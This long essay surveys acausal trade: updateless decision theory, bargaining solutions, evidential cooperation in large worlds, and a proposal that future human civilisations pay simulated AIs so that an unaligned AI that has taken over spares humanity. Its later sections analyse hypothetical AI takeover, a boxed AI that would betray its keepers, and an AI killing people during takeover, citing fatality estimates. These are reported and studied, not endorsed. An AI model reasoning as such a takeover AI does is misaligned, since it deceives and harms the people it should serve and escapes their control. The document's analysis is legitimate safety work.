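An agent could in principle get both benefits if it knew exactly when each fact would matter. If it needed a digit only to answer a quiz show question, it could commit to computing the digit for the show, answering, and then forgetting it. Real agents can't foresee all the uses of what they learn. They also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what they had learned.

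Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent might be afraid of information. In his view, such an agent learns freely and responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted. It would be better off ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it for knowing something and harmed itself by doing so. The paperclip deal supports this view, because the paperclip maximiser can compute as many digits as it likes and still hand over control, and nobody penalises it for doing so. Great computing power therefore doesn't in itself disqualify a party from such a trade.

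Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but replied that they still have to decide in advance which facts their actions may depend on. They decide using their prior, the beliefs they start from, so agents with different priors may decide differently and fail to coordinate. Suppose a weak agent starts out knowing the first thousand digits of pi, and a strong agent the first billion. The weak agent would honour a deal over the millionth digit, but the strong agent was never uncertain about that digit. They could still make a deal over the trillionth digit if each knew which digits the other started out knowing.

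Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents will converge on the same, high degree of updatelessness, adopt roughly the same state of ignorance for acausal trade, and easily reach efficient agreements when they meet. Sharing a state of ignorance would matter most for trades with much weaker parties such as humans. Soto isn't persuaded by Yudkowsky's expectation that very capable agents will find a way to coordinate, because a more capable bargaining partner also finds more ways to take a larger share. Similarly, improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself.

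One commenter proposed a simple rule under which an agent ignores its observations but acts on everything it has calculated. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still cooperates in the more realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. It would refuse the paperclip deal, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted, as Drescher had, that the line between observation and calculation is clear. Other agents might also break the rule if they expected to gain by doing so.

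A single correct prior would help. In the discussion of Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Kosoy argued that there isn't one, because each prior does well in the universes to which it assigns high probability. Dai would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary, and counted logical updatelessness among the problems nobody had definitively solved.

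### Revising the starting point

An agent can also commit before it has thought of everything that matters. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should ask what probability it ought to have assigned to it at the start, and then follow the policy that would have been best under the corrected prior, whereas a closed-minded agent would stick to its original plan.

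Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a perfect predictor. Swerving while the predictor drives straight is worth −1 to her, a crash is worth −10, and driving straight while the predictor swerves is worth 0. She commits to driving straight, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor drives straight anyway, and Alice realizes for the first time that some predictors might do so whatever she does. If she should have assigned probability *p* to such stubborn predictors, her original policy was worth −10*p*, and a policy of swerving when the predictor drives straight was worth −1. She should therefore swerve if *p* is above 1/10. She remains updateless because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence that it is stubborn.

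An ordinary predictor can exploit this by driving straight on purpose, so that Alice will think of stubborn predictors and swerve. This is especially dangerous for a weaker party, since a stronger one may know of many possibilities the weaker party hasn't considered and can choose which to bring to its attention. Macé and colleagues also describe a version that refuses to revise its policy when that would make it exploitable in this way. They prefer the first version, because the second can require Alice to follow a policy she no longer thinks was best, and to crash if the predictor really is stubborn.

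The proposal only partly helps with the paperclip deal, and Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work. An agent that computes the digit hasn't thought of a new possibility, because it already knew that the digit was either odd or even, so under the proposal it should still honour the deal. One of the proposal's originators, commenting on Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, mentioned reflection on how to set priors as a second ground for revising them. An agent might conclude on reflection that it should never have treated an easily computed digit as a coin toss.

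*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* tests the fixed prior with a repeated mugging. Omega asks for $100 every week, forever, always over the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the $100. By the original prior, paying is worth $4,950 in the hundredth week, just as in the first, although the agent has by then given away $9,900 for nothing. Demski expects many readers to lose patience, and sooner if Omega uses a digit of pi. Demski adds in a later comment that the bargain is more compelling for a very late digit than for an early one.

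Demski therefore considers requiring an agent to take every fact into account eventually, though perhaps long after learning it. Such an agent would honour a deal over a digit for a while and then stop. Two agents could trade on this basis only until one of them took the digit into account.

One objection is that an agent that abandons its starting point has a reason to rewrite itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied that nobody had proved that UDT agents would keep using UDT either, and that an agent with a poor enough prior would probably replace UDT. The later proofs by Demski and colleagues assume a sensible prior.

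*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, turns the idea into a procedure. It treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent updates on everything it has learned and acts on that. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in bargaining theory. No hypothesis can end up worse off than if the agent had updated.

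In Demski's example, an AI doesn't yet know whether humans value rainbows or puppies, but it will find out within seconds. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose the value under each hypothesis also includes what the AI would have made had the other been true. At even odds, always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, while making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected value of 95. An ordinary updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies. Geometric UDT rules this out, because the value under the puppy hypothesis would be 0 instead of the 90 from the fallback.

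The same protection rules out the paperclip deal. The paperclip maximiser's fallback is to keep control whenever it has it, which yields 10^10 paperclips if the digit is odd and none if it is even. Handing over control yields none if the digit is odd and 10^20 if it is even. The deal leaves the "odd" hypothesis worse off, so that hypothesis rejects it. Demski had noticed the same difficulty with counterfactual mugging, and hoped that the hypotheses might accept such losses as part of a larger bargain.

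Whether the deal is worth accepting under every hypothesis depends on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. Suppose the deal covers two digits on the same terms, with a separate universe at stake for each. If the only hypotheses are that the first digit is odd or that it is even, the expected gain from the second digit is about 0.5 × 10^20 paperclips under both, so the deal is worth accepting under both. If there is a separate hypothesis for each combination, the deal loses 2 × 10^10 paperclips under the hypothesis that both digits are odd, so it is not worth accepting under that one. An agent that has already computed both digits could defend either division.

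## Sharing the gains when one world has far more to give

Two parties that predict each other equally well may still have very different amounts to offer. For example, suppose one optimiser, a program that pursues a single goal, gets most of its value from time, and another gets most of its value from space. Each runs in its own world, which is equally likely to have plenty of time or plenty of space. A world with plenty of time can produce 10 units of value for the time optimiser or 1 for the space optimiser, and a world with plenty of space can produce 1 for the time optimiser or 10 for the space optimiser.

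If each agent serves only its own goal, it gets 10 units in a world that suits that goal and 1 in a world that doesn't, or 5.5 on average. Both could instead serve whichever goal suits the world they are in, running the other's program if necessary. Each then has an even chance of getting 10 units from its own world and an even chance of getting 10 from the other's, for an average of 10 in total.

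Now suppose both know they are in the wrong kind of world, and that the time optimiser's world is a thousand times richer. The time optimiser can make 1,000 units for itself or 10,000 for its partner, while the space optimiser can make 1 for itself or 10 for its partner. In a complete swap, the time optimiser would lose 1,000 units and receive 10. But it can offer a small part of its world in return for all of its partner's. If it offers 0.1%, it loses 1 unit and receives 10, and so does the space optimiser. Any share between 0.01% and 1% leaves both better off.

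The deal works because each optimiser can turn 1 unit of its own value into 10 for the other. Both can gain whenever the product of these two rates is above 1, and here it is 100. If both worlds had plenty of space, the space optimiser would have to give up 10 units to make 1 for its partner, a rate of 0.1. The product would then be 1, and no trade could help both, whether or not their worlds were equal. Gains from trade depend on these rates and not on who has more, a principle economists call comparative advantage.

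Descriptions of acausal trade often add that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. This is true, but it requires less wealth than it may seem to. A very poor world can meet the condition if its richer partner can give small amounts in return. If the richer party could hand over only everything or nothing, as in Dai's deal over control of the universe, it would refuse, unless it could hand over everything with a small probability. Fixed costs may also prevent trade. The time optimiser can gain at most 9.9 units, just under 1% of its wealth, so it has no reason to trade if finding out what its partner wants costs 10 units. If its world were a million times richer than its partner's, it could gain at most about 0.001%.

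### A bargain nobody negotiates

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Johannes Treutlein, 2018, revised 2023) covers a form of acausal trade that relies on the parties' similarity instead of on simulations. In a large enough universe, some distant civilisations probably reason much as we do, so our decision to cooperate is evidence that they cooperate too. Treutlein treats the terms of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as a bargaining problem, although the parties never negotiate. They have to arrive at the same terms separately, which is more likely if those terms follow from a few plausible principles.

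A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs that the parties could jointly produce, and a disagreement point, which is what they get without a deal. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's aims. Alice gets 1 unit of value for every unit that either of them spends on her aims. Bob's returns diminish, so either of them must spend ½*x*² units of resources to produce *x* units of value for him.

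The Nash bargaining solution, which Demski used to settle disputes between an agent's hypotheses, maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. If *A* and *B* are the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice's aims, it maximises

(*A* + *B* − 10) × (√(2(10 − *A*)) + √(2(5 − *B*)) − √10).

| | Alice spends on Bob's aims | Bob spends on Alice's aims | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
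|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash solution | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.3 | 3.85 |

Alice and Bob can both gain because the fifth unit Bob spends on himself adds only 0.33 to his value, while the first unit from Alice adds 1.41. In an efficient deal, each spends the same amount on Bob's aims. If one spent more, they could both do better by shifting some spending from one place to the other.

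If Alice has 10,000 units instead of 10, the solution does not change. She still spends 1.85 units on Bob and he still spends 3.15 on her, but her gain of 1.3 is only 0.013% of what she had. The Nash solution depends only on gains over the disagreement point, and the units each party uses to measure value don't affect it. Wealth matters only if it changes what the parties can do for each other.

It does change that for the two optimisers. With equal worlds, the Nash solution is a complete swap, and each gains 9 units. When the time optimiser is a thousand times richer, it gives up 5.05 units, about 0.5% of its world, and gains 4.95 overall, while the space optimiser gains 49.5. Compared with a trade between equal worlds, the poorer party gains more and the richer party gains less.

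The basic Nash solution requires that swapping the parties' names change only who gets which payoff. Treutlein notes that this ignores how much each party contributes, which seems relevant to fairness. Oesterheld had suggested an alternative, which is to rescale everyone's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes and then maximise the sum. But this can leave a party worse off than if it had stayed out. In Treutlein's counterexample, one party can give up 1 unit to spare the other a loss of 3, and the other can do nothing in return. The sum is highest if the first party makes the sacrifice.

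### Partners one knows little about

Alice and Bob know each other's resources and aims, but distant civilisations would not. In the fuller version of Treutlein's model, chance assigns each civilisation a type, which specifies its values and what it can do. A civilisation knows its own type and has beliefs about how common the other types are. The model assumes that each civilisation's total value is a sum over universes, which excludes a civilisation that cares about, say, average happiness everywhere.

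If there are very many civilisations, almost everything that one of them values happens outside its own universe. The cost of a compromise to it is therefore mostly what other civilisations of its own type give up. It gains from the compromise if

An agent gains from acausal trade when the benefit from other types, weighted by how common it thinks they are, is greater than the loss from its own type's giving, weighted by how common it thinks its own type is.

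Suppose three quarters of civilisations are of one type and the rest are of another. All have the same resources, and spending on either type's aims has diminishing returns. A type gets a value of 1 if every civilisation serves only that type's aims. Without a deal, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. The Nash solution gives them about 0.92 and 0.39 if it weights each type by how common it is, or about 0.88 and 0.48 without the weights.

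Harsanyi and Selten justify such weights by arguing that the result shouldn't change if someone relabels half of a type as a separate type with the same aims and abilities. These weights make the number of civilisations matter more than their wealth, so a thousand civilisations that share the same aims get better terms than a single civilisation with a thousand times the resources.

The gains shrink if each type believes that most others are like itself. Each then gives less to partners it thinks are rare and also expects less from them, which Armstrong had earlier called a "double decrease". The table shows each type's gain over having no deal when two types are in symmetrical positions. Value grows with the square root of resources in one column and with their logarithm in the other, where returns diminish faster and each universe has a billion units.

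| Probability that another civilisation shares one's type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

### When some parties would rather leave

When a deal has more than two parties, some of them may do better by making a smaller deal of their own. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. In one of Treutlein's examples, A and B can do a lot for each other and for C, but C can do little for them.

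| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B cooperate without C | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Nash solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

A and B would leave the three-way deal, so it is not in the core. C can't offer them enough to stay. If it gave up all 3 units it makes for itself, A and B would gain only 0.5 each, and they could then provide C with at most 2 units without falling below 5. The Nash solution still gives C a gain because it assumes that if anyone refuses, A and B stop cooperating too. The requirement that each side offer something worthwhile therefore matters more when the other parties have alternatives.

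Sometimes no deal is stable if each party insists on at least what it would get without cooperation. In another example, A and B get 5 each without cooperation and C gets 15, because C benefits from what the other two do for themselves. A and B could pursue a shared aim worth 8 to each, but C would then get only 5. No outcome gives A and B at least 8 each and C at least 15.

Treutlein's remedy lowers what C can claim by setting its disagreement payoff to the most it can secure if the others make whichever efficient bargains are worst for it. Treutlein proves that, under this assumption about outsiders' behaviour, a stable outcome always exists when values add up across universes.

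The standard excludes outright threats. Otherwise, parties could choose their disagreement actions to get better terms, much as the players in the ten-dollar game gain from early commitments. The Nash solution could then leave one of them worse off than with no deal. Treutlein doubts that this matters much for ECL, since no one can make a threat, but leaves open which disagreement point is right.

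### When one choice says more about the other

Because the two parties know different things, one party's choice may be strong evidence about the other's, while the other's choice is only weak evidence about the first's. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when a deal is still possible.

In Finnveden's example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum. Each thinks that following the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob sends $2.33, each expects to gain about $0.17, which Finnveden suggests is the natural division. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Bob would send $2.25, and Alice would expect to gain about $0.13 and Bob $0.25. Equal gains make sense when both parties measure their gains in dollars, but they mean little when the parties have no common unit. Parties that use different rules for dividing the gains may also expect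 different amounts from each other.

Call the increase in probability that a party expects its choice to bring its influence. A deal is worthwhile for Alice if

(Alice's influence on Bob) × (what Bob's giving is worth to Alice) > (what Alice gives up).

The same condition applies to Bob with the names swapped. If one of them can scale its contribution up or down, the two conditions reduce to one, and a deal exists whenever the product of the two influences and the two exchange rates is above 1.

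For the time and space optimisers, the exchange rates multiply to 100, so the influences have to multiply to more than 0.01. Suppose the time optimiser, which is richer, has an influence of 5% and the space optimiser has 50%. The two exchange rates and two influences then multiply to 2.5, so they can still trade, but on a narrower range of terms. With full influence on both sides, the time optimiser could give up between 0.1 and 10 units. Now its partner's 10 units are worth 0.5 to it in expectation, so it will give up at most 0.5, and the space optimiser needs it to give up more than 0.2. A party whose choice is weaker evidence about the other's can therefore demand better terms. The deal still doesn't depend on how rich either one is.

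Finnveden also considers a paperclip maximiser that can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, and a staple maximiser that pays $6 for either. The first can give up one paperclip to make six staples, and the second can give up one staple to make one paperclip. If each has 10% influence on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so there is no deal.

The answer changes if there are vast numbers of both kinds of agent, and each agent has an influence of 20% on others of its own kind. When an agent decides to give, most of the resulting loss then comes from others of its kind giving too, and they become only 20 percentage points more likely to do so. Dividing by the 20% influence on each side gives 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so a deal is possible. The number of agents on each side cancels out, as wealth does, because the more numerous side can give less per agent. But both sides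 have to agree on these numbers, and each may reasonably think its own kind is more common than the other side thinks it is, since its own existence is evidence for that.

A deal therefore depends partly on how much more influence each party has over its own kind than over the other. If this ratio is the same on both sides, the paperclip and staples maximisers can make a deal only if their influence on each other is at least 41% of their influence on their own kind. The time and space optimisers need only 10%. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He focuses on humans and early AI systems, but thinks this probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. If he is right, many deals with good exchange rates would still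 fail.

### What fails without evidential reasoning

The feasible set, the Nash solution and the core depend only on what each party wants and can do, so they would be the same if the parties could meet and sign a contract. Without a contract, whether a party does its share depends on its decision theory. Treutlein develops the analysis only for evidential reasoning, but expects it to carry over to other theories that account for links between separate decisions.

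Treutlein proves that if the parties' choices are independent, the only equilibrium is for each to serve its own aims in its own universe. A causal reasoner does this even when the choices are linked. In Finnveden's condition for trade, its influence on the other party's choice counts as zero, so no exchange rate is high enough for it to trade.

In another of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types of civilisation. Each civilisation can make 3 units only for its own type, or 2 units for each type. A causal reasoner always chooses the first option. An evidential reasoner who is sure that all the others will choose as it does cooperates if there are ten others, because it expects its type to get 22 units that way and 18 otherwise. With only one other civilisation, the figures are 4 and 4.5, so the evidential reasoner also serves only its own type.

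Evidential reasoning also does not determine the terms. Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of shared beliefs under which everyone's choice looks best given what it suggests about the others' choices. Any arrangement that leaves no one worse off than having no deal can be such an equilibrium. The Nash solution is one of many, and a party that gives on Nash terms has to expect its partners to settle on the same terms.

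### Whether a very powerful party has a reason to take part

A party with vast resources may lose very little by giving some away. Suppose it has a billion units, and the value it gets from its universe grows with the logarithm of what it spends. Giving up 1% reduces that value by about 0.05%. If its partner's aims have the same kind of returns, that 1% provides 78% of the value the partner would have got from the whole universe. Even when returns diminish less steeply, a party that devotes everything to its own aims can often redirect the first small part and lose almost nothing. The economist Robin Hanson calls this marginal charity.

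A rich party may also have many poor partners. If there are a thousand space optimisers for every rich time optimiser, together they can give each time optimiser 10,000 units, ten times what it could make alone. But a party whose aims have constant returns, such as making as many paperclips as possible, loses the same value with each unit it gives away, however much it has. If it owns most of what exists, the others have little to offer it.

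Having values that are already common has a similar effect, since there are fewer outsiders to trade with. But one participant in the discussion of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* pointed out that a party can probably contribute more to others when more of them have different values. In some models, this reverses whether having more like-minded agents favours cooperating or defecting.

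A powerful party might also cooperate to avoid being excluded. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms that such parties might share, suggests that the partners are those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, so anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement is automatically excluded. A party with many equals would lose a lot by being excluded, but one richer than all the others combined would lose little. Several rich parties could also trade with one another and leave the poor out, as A and B do with C.

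Great computing power further weakens the case for giving. A much more capable party probably reasons differently from a poor and simple one, so its choice is weaker evidence about what the other will do. If the richer party is an evidential reasoner and computes the poorer party's choice first, it keeps everything, as in the earlier cases, even if giving would take only a thousandth of its wealth. An updateless reasoner might still give, but only if it would have agreed to the trade before it knew which of them would be rich.

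## A weak civilisation that offers a powerful AI payment for being spared

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips takes control of the world from the humans who built it. They have nothing to offer that it couldn't take. But there may be other histories in which similar people built AI safely and went on to control whole galaxies. Those people could reward AIs that spare the humans they defeat, and an AI that foresaw this might spare its own. These histories all exist on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, while on others they are only possibilities that the AI weighs before it knows which one is actual.

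The earliest version of this proposal that David Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. The most detailed version is Matolcsi's own *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a reply to Nate Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022).

### Why present humans cannot make the deal themselves

Soares imagines people who keep an AI locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They examine its code, don't really understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. They release it because their expected share seems to be a quarter of the universe. But they would also have released an AI that planned to betray them, since it would have looked the same to them, and that AI would get the whole universe instead of half. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain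 only if its release depends on whether it would do so. The humans therefore need to predict its behaviour well enough to release it only if it would keep its word. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could probably build a safe one instead.

The humans can't pay the AI out of what it gives them, either. If the AI hands over half the universe and they spend 1% of the universe on paperclips in return, it ends up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. Soares thinks threats also fail, because a capable AI would have a policy of ignoring them.

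*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that such an AI would have no practical reason to honour a deal with humans. Humans couldn't punish it, and it wouldn't want to spend a large fraction of the universe on them. Matolcsi agrees that these bargains would fail, but proposes asking the AI for only about one planet, in exchange for payment from histories in which humans never lost control.

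### Payment by the humans who kept control

Matolcsi's proposal works as follows.

1. In a history where humans keep control, their successors use a small part of their resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build powerful AI.
2. In some simulations an AI takes over. It is clever enough to do that, but not to tell that its world is a simulation.
3. The successors watch what it does. To qualify for payment, it must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave the humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.
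4. If it qualifies, the successors reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. Otherwise it gets at most a server to run on.
5. An AI that has really taken over can't rule out that it is one of the simulated ones, so it spares its humans too.

The AI in the last step never receives anything. The planets go to simulated AIs in other histories, which is enough for an AI that values paperclips wherever they are. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, and would still give 2 planets if only a small population survived.

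The deadline in step 3 serves the same purpose as the early first stage in policy selection. An AI that goes on to colonise galaxies will become confident that its world is real, since few simulators would simulate anything so large, but by then it will already have bound itself. The AI may find it difficult to rewrite its own goals reliably, but Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs.

### What the AI stands to gain

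Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to being in one of these simulations, and suppose that otherwise its world is real. If it spares the humans, it gains 10 planets if it is in a simulation and loses 1 if it isn't, so it should spare them if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If *p* is 50%, sparing them gains it 4.5 planets on average. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the simulators would pay, the threshold for *p* rises to 1/6. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the threshold is about 91%.

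The successors can raise *p* by running more simulations. Soares replied that this shouldn't influence an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips across all histories. Suppose humans keep control in one of every 100 histories. An AI with a policy of sparing them gives up one planet in each of the other 99 and receives planets only in that one, so the successors there have to hand out more than 99 planets in total for the AI to gain. Dividing these among a million simulated AIs instead of ten makes no difference. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons so consistently, but doubts that the first AI to take over will reason that way.

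Sparing humans may also require the AI to give up more than a planet. The fastest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and an AI that keeps Earth habitable would have to start more slowly. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out of reach each year. If aliens are expanding towards Earth, the annual loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. A reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* offers a guess that sparing humans would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

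Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Soares, suggested figures for estimating the payment. If civilisations that evolved naturally control 1% of all resources across histories, and spend a millionth of that on rescues, the expected payment is worth one hundred-millionth of a universe. The table compares this with the loss from delay.

| Delay from sparing humans | Share of the universe lost | Payment as a multiple of the loss |
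|---|---|---|
| One year, with aliens approaching | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| One month, with aliens approaching | 1 in 1.2 billion | 12 |
| One year, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 50 |
| One month, no aliens | 1 in 60 billion | 600 |

The AI breaks even in the worst case and does well in the others. But this result depends heavily on the payers controlling 1% of all resources. If they control only a billionth, they would have to give up a sixtieth of everything they own in the best case, and ten times everything they own in the worst.

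Sparing humans takes such a small share of the AI's resources only once the AI has won. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers offering an AI resources in return for not attempting a takeover. If the AI has a 50% chance of success and values resources in proportion to their amount, it will want more than half the universe. For the same reason, the promise of a few planets won't restrain an AI during the takeover. If killing millions of people raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, that would be worth a million times as much to it as Greenblatt's expected payment. Matolcsi concedes that the proposal offers little protection against killing during a takeover.

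In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt later included such payments among the reasons an AI might keep people alive. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. These figures also reflect the possibility that the AI cares a little about humans for their own sake, so they don't isolate the effect Greenblatt expects from trade.

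### Whether waiting for stronger successors solves the prediction problem

Unlike present humans, the successors can run a young AI, see how it treats its humans, and hand over the planets only if it spares those humans. But this reverses the roles, because the young AI is now the weaker party and has to predict a civilisation far more capable than itself. The successors are in the same position as the stronger party in the one-shot exchange, since they gain nothing by handing over the planets once they have watched the AI spare its humans.

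An AI that reasons purely causally has a reason to spare humans if it might be in a simulation, because sparing them there would bring about the payment. Simulation doesn't give the successors a comparable causal reason to pay, so they need evidential or updateless reasoning, or a promise they feel bound to keep.

The successors also make the whole sacrifice, giving up ten planets that they could have filled with flourishing people so that an AI elsewhere will leave one alone. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare. It appeals to people who are afraid that an AI will kill everyone they know, a fear the successors will no longer have. Soares expects the successors to prefer spending the resources on themselves.

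Matolcsi hoped a public commitment would help, partly because a future AI might read it. One reader compared this to a child who vows to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of their money. The reader replied that people today value extra money less the more they have, but that this may not be true of successors who can turn every planet into something they value. Others warned that firm commitments could expose people to blackmail. In the end, Matolcsi promised only to argue for the scheme, and contribute to it, if no serious new objection appears.

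A young AI can accept the deal despite much doubt about whether the successors will pay, as the earlier calculation shows. A more serious problem is that its prediction has to depend on what they would actually do. Greenblatt points out that the AI makes the choices that require it to give up the most during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet predict well. If the AI would spare humans whether or not the successors pay, the successors can keep their planets. If the AI realises this, it has no reason to spare anyone. Greenblatt thinks a binding, well-specified commitment might work even if the AI predicts poorly, but that again requires present humans to bind their successors.

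So the delay mostly shifts the difficulty from humans, who no longer have to work out what the AI is thinking, to the AI, which has to predict whether their successors will keep the promise. It has some evidence, since it can study what people wrote and how they usually treat promises they made before becoming rich.

Several participants suggested that the successors could also do without the AI by simulating the people who died and letting them live on in the successors' own universe. This avoids a trade, but it appeals only to those who think a re-created person is the same person who died.

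### How many histories go well

Soares mainly doubts that the winners would have enough resources to make the payment. A civilisation that fails to control its AI was probably far from succeeding, so nearly all the histories that branched off from it recently will have failed too. If success required 75 independent coin tosses to land differently, only about one history in 4 × 10^22 goes well. At that ratio, Soares estimates, the winners could hardly secure a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they had.

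Greenblatt and Matolcsi argued that this is hard to reconcile with Soares's choice of career. Suppose Soares's work lowers the risk of a takeover by one in ten billion. Whether someone like Soares is born can depend on a single chance event, so histories that split 35 years ago must differ in their risk of takeover by at least that much. Even over ten years, chance might give such a person one more week of healthy work, which would lower the risk by about one in ten trillion. Soares agreed that 50 years would be long enough for chance to matter, and said the extreme figure was for people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching.

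The argument counts against Soares's figure but doesn't show that the winners could afford the trade. If only one history in ten trillion goes well, the winners would need over 160 times everything they own to cover even the cheapest case in the table. The trade would work only if the odds were much better than this argument establishes, or if there were payers from outside recent human history.

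Greenblatt proposed a kind of insurance among civilisations that don't yet know how competent they are. Suppose three species on different planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. They agree that any species that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on rescuing those that don't. Each species' chance of dying out then falls from 1/2 to 1/8, because a single species that keeps control can save the others.

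Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. The healthier members can see the tumour and will refuse to admit the smoker. Greenblatt answered that everyone would have wanted to join before learning their own odds, just as both agents would have accepted Dai's deal before they computed the digit of pi. Soares was suspicious of an offer that looks good only if one doesn't think about it too hard. The civilisations in the pool may also all fail together, if controlling AI is too difficult for any civilisation at about humanity's level.

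Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of similar civilisations would fail. If one in a thousand succeeds, the case in the table that requires the most resources would take only about a hundred-thousandth of what the successful civilisations have. The proposal therefore depends more on how closely failures are linked than on humanity's own chances.

### Rival bidders and countless possible partners

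The winners also have to know what to offer. Their counterparts may have lost to an AI that wants paperclips, or to one that wants giant gold obelisks. A reader of Matolcsi's post supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals. There would then be about 10^30 possible AIs, and no civilisation could give ten planets to each.

Matolcsi replied that no single civilisation has to pay every kind of AI. The winners in each history could pick one AI to pay at random, in proportion to how often each kind arises. If an AI with a particular goal takes over in one losing history in 10^30, the winners pay that kind of AI in one winning history in 10^30. The two factors cancel, so the number of possible goals doesn't affect the calculation.

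Soares doubted that the winners could sample so accurately. They could invent AIs that look plausible, but most of those might never arise anywhere, leaving almost nothing for the real ones. Matolcsi answered that a young AI can't tell either whether it is a kind that really arises. The two agreed to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges, but Soares conceded the point while they were working out the terms. Soares also accepted that the winners could avoid the problem by looking for real alien civilisations in their own universe that are about to lose control of an AI.

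Soares thinks this reduces the scheme to a simpler one, in which an AI could store copies of its makers' brains and sell them to any interested aliens it meets. Some buyers might be kind, but others might want human minds for purposes of their own. The AI could also still kill people once it had copied their brains, whereas Matolcsi wants people to stay physically alive.

Other bidders might want something else. Soares imagines an AI in another history that offers two planets of paperclips in return for one of staples. An AI with billions of planets can accept both this offer and the humans' offer of ten planets for sparing Earth, because it gains from each. To cancel the humans' offer, someone would have to offer the AI more for destroying Earth than the humans offer for sparing it. Matolcsi thinks few others would care enough about Earth to do this.

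A commenter suggested that the victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which young AIs prosper by ignoring humans. This shouldn't sway a young AI that wants paperclips. If the extra simulations offer it no reward, they lower the probability that its world is real and the probability that humans are simulating it in the same proportion, so sparing humans remains the better bet. If they reward it with planets, those planets come from an AI that would have filled them with paperclips anyway. An AI that mainly wants to survive might reason differently, since its later self could promise to keep every simulated copy alive. Matolcsi was unsure what such an AI would do, but noted that sparing humans would still be a precaution that takes few resources.

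Another commenter asked why the AI should consider only humans. In another history, the ancestors of crocodiles might have produced a civilisation. Suppose their descendants control 20% of the histories that began in the Triassic, and humans with a safe AI control only 0.01%. An AI looking for trading partners might then care more about what crocodiles want, and perhaps humans should already do the same. Matolcsi answered that people who lived through the danger have a special reason to trade for the survival of others like them. That makes humans the most likely to trade for human lives, but a young AI would still have to work this out among an enormous number of possible partners.

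Tom Davidson argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that traders would have good reason to simulate a world like ours, which will soon be able to make binding deals. Even if someone ran the simulation for entertainment or historical research, traders would buy the information it produced about who gains power and what they want. One critic replied that nobody has a decision theory sound enough to show that acausal trade happens at all. Davidson thinks trade based on simulations makes sense even for causal reasoners.

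The same critic pointed out that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders can study only a sample, so they base their offers on what civilisations are like on average. A civilisation that nobody has simulated individually can then benefit from the others' generosity without giving anything itself, and if enough civilisations do this, trade may collapse.

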